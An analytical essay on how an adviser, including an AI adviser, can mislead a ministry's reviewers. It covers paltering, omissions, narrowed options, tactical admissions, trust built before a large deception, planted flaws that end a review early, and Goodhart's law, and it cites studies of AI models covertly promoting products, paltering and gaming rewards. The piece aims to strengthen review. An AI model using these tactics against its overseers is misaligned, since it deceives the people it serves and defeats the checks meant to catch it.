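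Compared with lying, paltering did much worse here than in the land sale, probably because few true facts support a typical conspiracy theory, while one true fact about the buyer's past was enough to suggest the wrong plan for the land. The payments case looks more like the land sale, since any established supplier has some satisfied customers.

A ministry that uses an AI reviewer also has trouble detecting what the file leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on notes of medical consultations. Each reviewer had the transcript and scored two versions of a note, one with a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the reviewers scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the reviewer's design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent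 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

Rewording the instructions did not help much. Having the reviewer list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the version that caught the most still found only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. The method also needs a full record, and in the ministry the adviser may be the one who holds it.

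AI reviewers can also be reluctant to call a true statement misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let them give a "conflicting" verdict for cases that included literally true but cherry-picked claims, and found that they used it too rarely. The usual tests of AI advisers rarely look for such claims either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks relevant to AI deception. All 50 tested for fabrication and nine tested for omission, but only three touched on statements that are true and misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that paltering, or misleading with true statements, became more frequent and more harmful after models were trained on human feedback, so an AI adviser may palter without any hidden aim.

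### The requirement and the shortlist

An adviser can also put the distortion in a premise that nobody thinks of as part of the advice. Suppose the file begins by saying that every bank must move off the old system within eighteen months. Supplier A has offered twenty-four months, so it is ruled out. When the reviewers ask what the recommendation assumes, the adviser lists assumptions about Supplier B's staffing and prices. The reviewers test whether B can meet the deadline, but they don't ask where the deadline came from. If the old system could safely run for another three years, the recommendation depends on a requirement that the adviser chose because it excludes A.

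Narrowing the options works similarly. A may offer a basic package and a more expensive one with enough engineers to finish sooner. If the adviser asks A to quote only for the basic package, the reviewers will compare B with a real rival, as Ellerman recommends, but only with A's weaker offer. The file can truthfully record that the ministry considered A.

There is good evidence that an adviser can steer a choice by underselling the alternatives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, either from a search page or by talking to an AI model. The experimenters had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who talked to a model instructed to promote them.

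When the instructions also told the model to hide what it was doing, the figure was 40.7 per cent. Participants in that group identified the books the model had promoted with an average accuracy of only 9.5 per cent.

The models seldom invented facts. The tactics most closely associated with success were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. This does not prove that the caveats caused the choices, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Choosing an e-book is also a small decision that nobody reviews. Still, a ministry reviewer who checks every claim in favour of B could miss a file that works mainly by making A look dull and risky.

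The narrowing can begin earlier, when the adviser finds out what the principal needs. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asks customers about their preferences before recommending one of two products. Telling the assistant not to ask about the rival product's most important feature made the simulated choices worse, while a mild incentive to favour the sponsor had no effect. No real customers took part and the experimenters invented the preferences, so the result only illustrates how the method works. An adviser in the ministry could do the same by asking the banks about speed but never about reliability.

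### Prepared answers and supplied sources

An adviser who knows the five questions can rehearse the answers. The adviser might include in the file a contingency plan for the worst case, with a budget and a named manager, and admit a small fault or two to look candid. Honest advisers also prepare for questions, so a polished answer is no sign of deceit. But reviewers have limited time, and considering a good answer to an expected objection leaves them less time to find an unexpected one.

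An adviser that can reply is also more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. Talking with an AI adviser changed far more answers than just being told which answer was correct.

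Some of the AI advisers always argued for the wrong answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, these advisers persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for advisers who were always right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong advisers persuaded them 21 per cent of the time and the right ones 67 per cent. The advisers were free to lie and the questions were hard, so the 48 per cent is not an estimate of how often paltering would succeed. But the minister is much like the participants who got no feedback, because problems with B may take two years to appear and nobody will find out how A would have done.

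Such an adviser may not need to know much psychology. Sabour's *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which AI agents with a hidden aim influenced decisions about purchases and personal conflicts. Agents with only the aim could be as effective as those that also had established psychological tactics.

The adviser may also supply the evidence for a check that the reviewers regard as independent. In the payments case, the adviser gives them the telephone numbers of the three satisfied banks, a consultant's report that B paid for, and the spreadsheet behind the cost estimate. Although the reviewers examine this material themselves, the adviser selected it.

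AI reviewers appear to be vulnerable to this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether they notice outdated documents, and they caught fewer when the file truthfully stated that no replacement was on record. The paper also cites work in which AI code auditors missed more flaws after another tool gave them false assurances, and instructions did not reliably restore their performance. The effect varies with the task, since AI reviewers often ignore a wrong reference answer.

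### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A more systematic review might seem harder to prepare for. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The CIA publishes Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) on its website. The technique has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
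2. List the important evidence and assumptions for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix of evidence against hypotheses, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix, removing evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than confirm them.
6. Work out how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or misleading.
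7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Software for ACH turns the judgements in the matrix into scores. An item that fits a hypothesis scores zero, and an item that conflicts with it scores below zero, and further below if the item is credible and relevant. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely. The next table applies the scoring to an invented review of whether B will finish on time, in which the reviewer rates every item as highly relevant.

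| Evidence | Credibility | B will finish on time | B will finish late |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's last large project overran | Medium | −3 | 0 |
| The ministry's engineers doubt the timetable | High | −2 | 0 |
| A trial with two banks kept to schedule | High | 0 | −2 |
| **Total before the references** | | **−5** | **−2** |
| First foreign bank reports that B finished on time | Medium | 0 | −3 |
| Second foreign bank reports that B finished on time | Medium | 0 | −3 |
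| **Total after the references** | | **−5** | **−8** |

Without the foreign references, the matrix points to a late finish. Adding one reference produces a tie, and adding the second makes an on-time finish look more likely. Both references are genuine, and the adviser only had to choose them. The reviewer mistakenly treated them as strong evidence against a late finish. B could easily have satisfied two small customers and still be unable to handle a large one, so the references should have counted for very little.

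Experiments suggest that people who use ACH make this kind of mistake. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants of varying reliability. Half the design used ACH, with a matrix like the one above, and a control group used no technique.

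ACH did not improve any measure of sound reasoning. The six cases formed three pairs with the same structure and the labels swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers within each pair. The average discrepancy was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. In the matrices, evidence that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still had about 32 per cent of the influence of perfect evidence. That figure is rough because the statistical model behind it explained little of the variation in the ratings.

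Karvetski and Mandel also describe earlier studies that found ACH did harm. In one, users tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. The adviser in the payments case could exploit this if both foreign references drew on the same consultant's report. In an experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), intelligence analysts who used ACH were less likely than a control group to take account of relevant base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. Their final conclusions were also less likely to agree with the judgements they had made just before, although the sample was small.

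These experiments show that the technique does not reliably stop people from giving weak evidence too much weight, an error the adviser needs them to make. None of the experiments included a deceiver, so they don't show how often planted evidence would succeed.

Defenders of ACH can reasonably reply that most participants in these studies were not experienced users of the technique, and that the tasks were much simpler than real intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel used vaguely worded and uncertain evidence partly to meet that objection, but their participants were still members of the public. If analysts use ACH as Heuer intended, the fourth step should remove the foreign references and the sixth should reveal how much depends on them. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* also recommends the method to analysts who want to leave an audit trail. A second reviewer could find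 the two scores of −3 in the matrix and ask what justified them, which is harder to do with an unwritten judgement.

### Deception as a hypothesis of its own

Another reply is to change the technique. Stech and Elsässer (2004) worried in *Midway Revisited* that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive, because it leads them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence. Analysts may then forget to ask how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

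Their example is the detection of krypton gas in a country that may be enriching uranium. They describe krypton as a by-product of enrichment, so finding it seems to point to a nuclear programme. But companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release some on purpose to frighten its neighbours. Suppose the chance of a programme is initially 20 per cent, and the chance of detecting krypton is 90 per cent if there is one. If the chance of detecting krypton without a programme is only 5 per cent, finding it raises the chance of a programme to about 82 per cent. If the chance of detecting it without a programme is 60 per cent, finding it raises the chance of a programme only to about 27 per cent.

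Stech and Elsässer's version, ACH-CD, requires analysts to estimate both probabilities for every item and to include deception among the hypotheses. In the payments case, the reviewer would add a third column for the possibility that B will finish late and somebody has arranged the file to hide it. In that case, the reviewer would expect favourable references from small customers and none from a large customer. An ordinary list of evidence would probably leave out the absence of a large customer's reference.

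The method aims to correct four errors, which Stech and Elsässer take from earlier research on how people detect fraud:

- Analysts overlook something odd, or dismiss it too soon.
- They notice it but blame a gap in the information or a processing mistake.
- They accept that it is odd but don't recognise it as a sign of deception.
- They suspect deception but don't test the idea against all the evidence and the deceiver's likely goals.

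A reviewer who sees that no large bank has given a reference could make any of these errors. The second is especially tempting because an innocent explanation is nearly always available, such as that a large customer never comments on its suppliers. Stech and Elsässer suggest looking for a pattern, because a coordinated deception should distort several sources in the same direction, whereas one unreliable source distorts only one part of the picture.

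Their main case is the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 the Japanese navy set out to invade Midway Island, expecting to surprise the US Pacific Fleet. American codebreakers and analysts had already worked out about 90 per cent of the plan. The Americans used false radio traffic to suggest that their aircraft carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese fleet and sank four carriers.

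The Japanese planners had considered an ambush in their own exercises. But they took up the possibilities one at a time, dismissed the awkward ones, and never compared all of them with all the evidence. Stech and Elsässer later made this comparison using a Bayesian network, a model that updates linked probabilities as evidence arrives.

| Possible American response | Starting probability | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
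|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Not surprised, with carriers waiting near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

These figures are a much weaker test of the method than they look. Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities, and they call the starting values notional. Getting from 9 to 98 per cent requires the evidence as a whole to be about 500 times as likely with an ambush as without one, and nobody can say whether a Japanese analyst in 1942 would have judged the evidence that strong.

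A simpler comparison in the same paper supports the more modest conclusion that most of the improvement would have come from looking at all the evidence together. Stech and Elsässer just counted the items for and against each possibility. Ordinary ACH gave 9 for and 9 against the response that Japan expected, and 10 for and 7 against an ambush. ACH-CD gave 8 for and 9 against the expected response, and 9 for and 7 against an ambush. Adding deception made little difference to the count, and either version would have given the planners reason to doubt their plan.

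ACH-CD can become a known procedure too. Stech and Elsässer point out that someone planning a deception can use the same analysis to find out which signs to hide and which to imitate. An adviser who expected the reviewers to ask for a large customer might look for one that was satisfied for unrelated reasons.

### The cost of suspecting everyone

Adding a deception hypothesis to every file can lead to many false accusations, because most advisers are honest. Suppose a check flags 80 per cent of deceivers and 10 per cent of honest advisers. If 10 of 1,000 advisers are deceivers, it flags 8 of them and 99 honest advisers, so more than nine in ten accusations are false. Such mistakes are likely when checking for paltering, because every short brief leaves something out, and an honest adviser's choice of facts can look like a deceiver's.

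Wrongly suspecting deception can do serious harm, as the CIA learned from the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. Some CIA officers believed he was a Soviet plant, and the agency held him without trial for more than three years before accepting his defection as genuine. Heuer, who had researched and taught the deception practices of opposing services, later analyzed the case in detail, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*.

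A deceiver can also exploit suspicion. Stech and Elsässer describe the "double play", a tactic in which the deceiver lets the truth appear in a weak or suspicious form so that the other side rejects it. In the ministry, a correct warning about B might come from a lobbyist who works for A. The adviser only has to mention who sent it, and a reviewer who has learned to distrust interested parties may reject it.

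General wariness offers little protection. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, of the participants who were warned that the model would promote certain books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. The participants in *First Impressions* (2026) were sceptical of AI summaries and said they preferred reviews by other users, but the summaries were the stronger influence on them about twice as often as they realised.

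Directing the suspicion at particular pieces of evidence takes less work and is fairer. A reviewer can take the few items that could reverse a recommendation and ask how likely the ministry would be to see each one if the recommendation were wrong. If reviewers do this with every file, no adviser is singled out. In the invented matrix, the reviewer would start with the two foreign references, and might resolve the doubt by calling a large customer that the adviser had not suggested. This check would not help with the eighteen-month deadline, which never appears in the matrix.

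## Small admissions that make an adviser look candid

How hard reviewers test evidence depends partly on how far they trust the person who supplied it. An adviser can influence that trust by volunteering a fault. In the payments case, the adviser might admit in the file that supplier B's training materials are poor and that bank staff will need an extra week to learn the new system. This is true, but it has no bearing on whether B can move every bank within eighteen months. It is a selective concession, an admission that does the adviser little harm and makes them look candid. Unlike the favourable facts an adviser selects when paltering, it counts against the adviser's own recommendation, so readers are more inclined to take it as a sign of honesty.

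### When an admission is evidence of honesty

Readers are right to trust an adviser more for admitting a fault if honest advisers admit faults more often than deceivers do. Suppose again that 10 per cent of advisers are deceivers, and that the minister expects 60 per cent of honest advisers and 20 per cent of deceivers to admit a minor fault. Out of 1,000 advisers, 540 honest ones and 20 deceivers would then admit one. For the minister, the chance that an adviser who admits a fault is a deceiver therefore falls from 10 per cent to 20 in 560, or about 3.6 per cent.

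Deceivers who know that the minister reasons like this have a motive to admit something. If 80 per cent of them do, the admissions come from 540 honest advisers and 80 deceivers, so about 12.9 per cent of the advisers who admit something are deceivers. The minister should therefore be slightly more suspicious after an admission than before it. The minister also misjudges the advisers who admit nothing, thinking that about 18 per cent of them are deceivers when the true figure is about 5 per cent.

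An admission, like the trial with ten banks, remains informative only if deceivers lose more by it than honest advisers do. Suppose any adviser gains 5 points by looking candid, because reviewers then ask fewer questions. Advisers lose only 1 point by admitting to poor training materials, so they all have a reason to do it. A deceiver who admits that B will probably take thirty months loses the whole scheme, say 50 points. An honest adviser, who wanted the best supplier and had no stake in B, loses perhaps 2 points by admitting the same delay, for the embarrassment and the work of rewriting the file. Only the honest adviser gains by admitting the delay.

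### Why biased experts make concessions

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an expert who knows all the arguments for and against two options and advises someone who doesn't know how many arguments there are. The expert can leave arguments out but cannot invent or alter them, and cannot prove that the list is complete. An honest expert reveals everything, while a biased expert wants one option to win whatever its merits.

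If biased experts hid every unfavourable argument, a report that contained two or three could come only from an honest expert, and the decision maker would believe it. Biased experts would then start including two or three. Their behaviour settles when they reveal every argument for their own side and some against it, varying the number of concessions so that a report with one is exactly as persuasive as a report with three.

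In an invented example, a file contains eight arguments for B. The minister might treat every such file with up to four arguments against B in the same way, and conclude that two-thirds of all the arguments favour B, as in a file with eight for and four against. A file with only one argument against B doesn't raise the minister's opinion of B any further, because a biased adviser may have hidden others. The adviser therefore neither gains nor loses by conceding up to four arguments. Conceding a fifth would lower the minister's opinion of B, so a biased adviser doesn't do it, and the minister can take a file with five or more at face value.

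In the published version, *Strategic argumentation* (2011), Dziuda again concludes that a biased expert always argues both sides and that the concessions do not sway the decision maker. No single biased expert gains by making concessions, but if they all stopped, concessions would become convincing.

Two further results relevant to the ministry are that biased experts exaggerate more when the decision maker expects honesty, and that a decision maker who knows the subject does better, because experience gives a more precise idea of how many arguments there should be. A reviewer who has handled several payments systems, for example, might notice that a file with eight arguments for B and two against has none about what happens when the system fails.

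A real adviser can lose less by making a concession than an adviser in Dziuda's model, where every argument carries the same weight. The adviser in the payments case, for example, can concede the point about the training materials and leave out the thirty months. The model also assumes that the decision maker discounts concessions correctly, but real readers may not.

### How readers respond to admissions

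Advertisers sometimes act as if concessions sway people. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the software dBase IV which disclosed that it cost more than its competitors and was worse at handling errors.

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions arguments against its own position. In a 1999 meta-analysis, communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages were on average more persuasive than one-sided messages when they rebutted the objections they raised, but could be less persuasive when they left them unanswered.

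These differences are small and unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average effect was a correlation of −0.002, where zero means no difference. They estimated that 95 per cent of similar new studies would find a correlation between −0.277 and 0.273, so in any particular case a two-sided message might be more or less persuasive than a one-sided one. The direction of the effect was also uncertain for 28 of the 30 kinds of message choice they examined, and specifying the audience or the content more closely rarely removed the uncertainty.

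An adviser therefore can't rely on a concession to win an argument, and would do better to concede a problem that has a ready answer. For example, the adviser could admit that the training materials are poor and then point to a budget for an extra week of training. But these studies measured whether people accepted the message, and a deceiver may care more about whether reviewers trust the person who wrote it. Research on "stealing thunder" addresses that question more closely.

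Stealing thunder means revealing damaging information about oneself or one's client before an opponent can. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the speaker didn't play the evidence down. The jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. The effect was the same whether or not opposing counsel also mentioned the evidence later.

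The tactic stopped working when opposing counsel told the jurors that the other side had just used it on them. That is more encouraging than Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, in which most participants still chose a promoted book after a warning, possibly because opposing counsel pointed to a particular admission, whereas the e-book warning was general.

A warning of this kind doesn't help readers distinguish honest admissions from tactical ones. If the minister responds by ignoring every minor admission, suspicion stays at 10 per cent for everyone. That figure is about right when 80 per cent of deceivers make admissions, but it is unfair to honest advisers when only 20 per cent do. A courtroom also has an opponent with a reason to expose the tactic, while a ministry may not.

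Careful reading also seems to weaken the effect. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* compared jurors who could consider the case thoroughly with jurors who could process it only superficially. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only in the second group, apparently because those jurors found the source credible and relied on that impression as a shortcut. A reviewer with one afternoon for a long file is probably more vulnerable than one with two weeks.

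The most detailed recent evidence comes from a team led by a psychologist at Cardiff University. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates in Canada and Spain. Participants read about a man named Brian, who was either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient. They learned about this from a third party or from Brian himself. In some versions Brian also explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem. The main experiment, with 201 students and the politician, produced these ratings on a nine-point scale:

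| How participants learned of the donation | Average trust in Brian |
|---|---|
| From a third party | 3.76 |
| From Brian, without explanation | 4.75 |
| From Brian, who explained why he was confessing | 5.63 |
| From Brian, who explained how he had found the problem | 5.73 |
| From Brian, with both explanations | 5.58 |

Across all six experiments, confessing increased trust modestly, with a correlation of 0.13, and either explanation added a small gain. The explanations did not make Brian seem more expert, and not every experiment showed the benefits on its own. This should concern a principal because Brian gained trust by talking about his reasons, without revealing anything more about the misconduct.

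These results don't transfer directly to the ministry, because they compare confessing with being exposed by somebody else. An adviser with a trivial fault can usually say nothing and expect that nobody will ever raise it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova and others, in which people gave more credit for a confession when a third party had been unlikely to discover the fault. That makes sense for serious misconduct, since the person gave up a good chance of escaping blame. But if people judge an admission about poor training materials the same way, they give the adviser credit for mentioning something that nobody would have bothered to look for.

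### Telling the truth until the stakes rise

An adviser with more patience can build trust over several years by giving good advice. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a principal who does not know whether an adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the principal loses. The principal can decide whether to trust the adviser only by how reliable the advice turns out to be. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate advice while little is at stake, and to exploit the resulting trust by lying when a decision is important enough. The principal then learns that the adviser is an enemy, so the adviser can profit from such a lie only once.

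Suppose the minister consults an adviser on four small contracts worth 1 point each and then on a payments system worth 20. An enemy adviser loses a decision's points by telling the truth about it and gains them by telling a lie the minister believes. Lying about the first contract gains the enemy 1 point and ends the relationship. An enemy who tells the truth about all four contracts loses 4 points but then gains 20 by lying about the payments system, for a net gain of 16. If the final decision were worth only 3 points, the enemy would lose 1 point overall by waiting and would do better to lie at once.

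Four truthful answers about small contracts should reassure the minister only if enemies sometimes lie about such contracts. If 10 per cent of advisers are enemies and they lie about half of all small contracts, the four answers reduce the chance that this adviser is an enemy to 0.7 per cent. If enemies never lie about small contracts, the chance is still 10 per cent.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested how people handle this problem. Each sender sent the same receiver one message per round for twenty rounds, and the receiver learned after each round whether the message was true. The fifth round counted for five or ten times as much as any other. Some senders were computers that always told the truth. The human senders earned more when the receiver's choices were further from the truth.

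About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. They earned more than senders who used other strategies, because most receivers who hadn't yet seen a lie weren't especially cautious in the fifth round.

A simple mistake could explain this. In the main version, 20 per cent of senders were computers, and receivers knew that the human senders lied half the time overall. A receiver who assumed that humans were equally likely to lie in every round would have put the chance of facing a computer at 80 per cent after four true messages, and the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10 per cent. But a human who was waiting to lie in the fifth round would have sent the same four true messages. Ettinger and Jehiel found that their results fitted a model in which three-quarters of participants reasoned in this coarse way. Participants showed some learning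 after playing the game several times.

A wartime case followed a similar pattern. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard, worked for British intelligence under the codename Garbo. He and an MI5 case officer invented a network of agents in Britain that the Germans believed was real. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, Garbo warned the Germans that the Allied invasion was under way. The warning was true, but the Allies had timed it so that the Germans could do little with it. Three days later he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas-de-Calais. This was false, but the Germans kept strong forces there for weeks. Several other Allied deceptions pointed to the same place, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo.

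Garbo's truthful warning sacrificed less than the truths in the example of the four contracts. In that example, the minister benefits from good advice and the enemy loses by it, whereas the Germans gained almost nothing from Garbo's warning because it came too late. That made it closer to the admission about training materials than to a real sacrifice. The Germans could have judged how strongly the warning indicated loyalty by asking what it had allowed them to do when it arrived.

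*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024), an unfinished draft, studies patience in a spy who may have secretly gained the ability to read an opponent's messages. Acting on the messages would give the spy away. The longer the spy holds back, the less suspicious the opponent becomes and the more openly they communicate, so the temptation to act grows. Once suspicion falls below a certain level, the opponent stops disguising anything and a spy who is listening always acts. Before that point the spy acts at random, so the opponent can never be sure from a quiet period that nobody is listening.

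The victim is most exposed when suspicion is low, whether the spy hides an ability, as their spy does, or an allegiance, as Garbo did. *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021) concludes that the more one intelligence organisation trusts a double agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it, because the agent can gain an advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts them.

Employers often start people on small decisions and promote them gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that this can be the best arrangement when one party may have a large hidden bias. In the model that party is the decision maker, not the adviser, but the incentive is similar, because a biased party has reason to behave well while more important decisions lie ahead. The larger the possible bias, the faster the stakes have to grow. In one example, each decision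 matters four times as much as the one before. Over five decisions, the last would account for three-quarters of the total stakes, and a biased party who got that far would have no further reason to behave well.

### Inspection that tapers as trust grows

Reviewers tend to check trusted advisers less, and *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) shows why this can be rational. In each period of the model, a sender either tells the truth or deceives, and a receiver either trusts the sender or pays for a check that reveals the truth. If a check exposes deception, the relationship ends. The receiver does best to check only while confidence in the sender's honesty is below a certain level. Each check that confirms the sender told the truth raises that confidence, so checks become rarer over time.

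Occasional checks can be enough to deter deception if the sender values the relationship. Let *B* be the gain from deceiving once and *p* the chance of a check. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the sender cares about the next period compared with this one. In a simplified version of the model, the sender who loses the relationship gives up the equivalent of *B* in every later period, which is worth *B*/(1 − *δ*). Deceiving and telling the truth are then equally attractive when

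*B* = *δ* × *p* × *B*/(1 − *δ*), which gives *p* = (1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

The receiver needs to check about 11 per cent of the time if *δ* is 0.9, and about 5 per cent of the time if it is 0.95.

In this model, the gain from deception is the same in every period, so the sender never has a reason to wait for a bigger prize. Suppose one decision offers a gain of 20*B* while the rest of the relationship is worth the same as before. With *δ* at 0.9, the formula requires checking more than 200 per cent of the time, which is impossible. So fear of losing the relationship can't deter this deception, and a check would help only if it caught the lie before the minister acted. If the ministry has relaxed its checks because of the adviser's record, they will be at their weakest when that decision arrives. The ministry should therefore base how much it checks on the size of the decision as well as the adviser's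 record, and it can also re-check trusted advisers at random.

The ministry should also count only tested advice toward an adviser's record. In Lukyanov's model, the receiver's confidence in the sender rises only after a check, because trusting without checking doesn't reveal whether the sender told the truth. If an adviser has served for ten years and the ministry has checked only two files, the record consists of those two files and any others that later events have tested.

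### Stopping at a planted flaw

A concession can also lead a reviewer to stop looking sooner. Reviewers often have to show that their work was worthwhile, which may be hard to do with a report that has no findings. An adviser can give them a finding by leaving a minor but visible flaw in the file, such as a wrong total in a cost table.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours, and each hour has a 10 per cent chance of revealing that B will need thirty months. A reviewer who uses all ten hours finds the delay about 65 per cent of the time. If the reviewer spots the wrong total in the first hour and stops at the end of it, the chance of finding the delay drops to 10 per cent. Stopping is tempting because the reviewer already has a finding to report, and further hours would bring little extra credit and perhaps a quarrel with a colleague. The adviser can thank the reviewer and correct the total, and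 everyone will think the review worked.

This argument rests on incentives, and an experiment with planted flaws might find a smaller effect. Radiologists have a similar problem called "satisfaction of search", in which finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another, although they have no quota to fill. In the ministry, the risk depends on how reviewers are rewarded. A reviewer whose reputation will suffer if B runs late has a reason to keep looking. Requiring three findings instead of one would not help much, since the adviser could plant three flaws. It would be better to set the search hours in advance and ask reviewers to report what they checked and found sound as well as what they found wrong.

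### Crediting only admissions that could change the decision

The minister could adopt a rule that an admission counts as a sign of honesty only if it might reverse the recommendation. Suppose B's bid is £40 million cheaper than A's. An admission that B's training will cost another £2 million would earn no credit, although the reviewers would still correct the figure. An admission that B might need another £50 million would earn credit, because it could make A the better choice. Reviewers should add up the small admissions before applying the rule, since several together might amount to £40 million.

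Dziuda's model supports this rule. A file with a few concessions could have come from either kind of adviser, but only an honest adviser would make enough to weaken the case for B. The rule can also make admissions much more informative. If 30 per cent of honest advisers but only 2 per cent of deceivers disclose something that could reverse their recommendation, such an admission would reduce the chance of deception from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

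This wouldn't help the 70 per cent of honest advisers who have no damaging admission to make, often because their recommendation is sound. If an adviser makes no such admission, the chance that they are a deceiver rises only from 10 to about 13.5 per cent, so the minister shouldn't treat its absence as a bad sign in itself.

Rewarding damaging admissions could also distort honest advice. Atakan and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which an unbiased adviser may withhold the truth at first to look unbiased and have more influence later. An honest adviser who prefers B might similarly exaggerate the doubts about B, and the minister might then reject the better supplier.

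A deceiver could try to meet the test by admitting a problem and immediately rebutting it. The file might acknowledge that B could take thirty months, then add that heavy contractual penalties make this very unlikely. The admission alone could change the decision, but the rebuttal prevents that, and O'Keefe's meta-analysis suggests that readers respond well to this combination. Reviewers should therefore give no credit for the admission until they have checked whether the penalties would really keep B on schedule. They should also check whether it told the minister anything new while there was still time to act, which Garbo's warning did not do.

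The rule is weakest against an adviser who is waiting for a larger decision. In the four-contract example, an enemy could accept losing a recommendation worth 1 point by admitting a fault in it, because the trust gained might be worth 20 points later. The loss would be large enough to pass the test for that contract, but the admission would be weak evidence of what the adviser will do when the payments system comes up.

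## What happens when passing the review becomes the goal

An adviser may plan from the start to spend years earning a ministry's trust and then exploit it. But a ministry that rewards whatever passes its review can end up with misleading advice even if nobody planned to deceive it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in 1997, gave the more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Both versions are now known as Goodhart's law.

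The ministry uses the review to measure the quality of advice. Good advice may pass more often than bad advice when advisers write what they think, but that can change once their careers depend on passing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure and a goal can diverge. The examples in this table are invented.

| Variant | How it works | Example in the ministry |
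|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for the error in the score | The best-scoring files are partly good and partly lucky |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Good files have longer lists of risks, but a 300-page list hides the important ones |
| Causal | The principal's own intervention breaks the link | Careful advisers used to commission outside reports, so the minister makes everyone commission one, and having one no longer indicates care |
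| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | An adviser who wants B to win supplies only satisfied customers as references |

The first three variants of Goodhart's law can occur without a deceiver. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant from AI training. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but a system rewarded for length will produce longer answers that are no better. The paper set aside the adversarial variant because the models of the time were too weak. We can no longer safely assume this, since the survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists manipulating tests among the ways language models exploit flawed rewards.

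Even the adversarial variant doesn't always need an adviser with a hidden aim. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because British officials paid for dead ones. Similarly, an adviser with no preference between A and B may still learn to write files that pass because he wants a promotion.

Another of their adversarial cases does involve a hidden aim that would be hard to detect. Suppose an adviser writes dozens of files a year, takes great care over those that recommend a favoured supplier, and writes the others carelessly. Every file is accurate, and the adviser's average score is ordinary. But the minister acts on the files that score highest, and most of those recommend the favoured supplier. A reviewer who reads one file at a time would not see the pattern.

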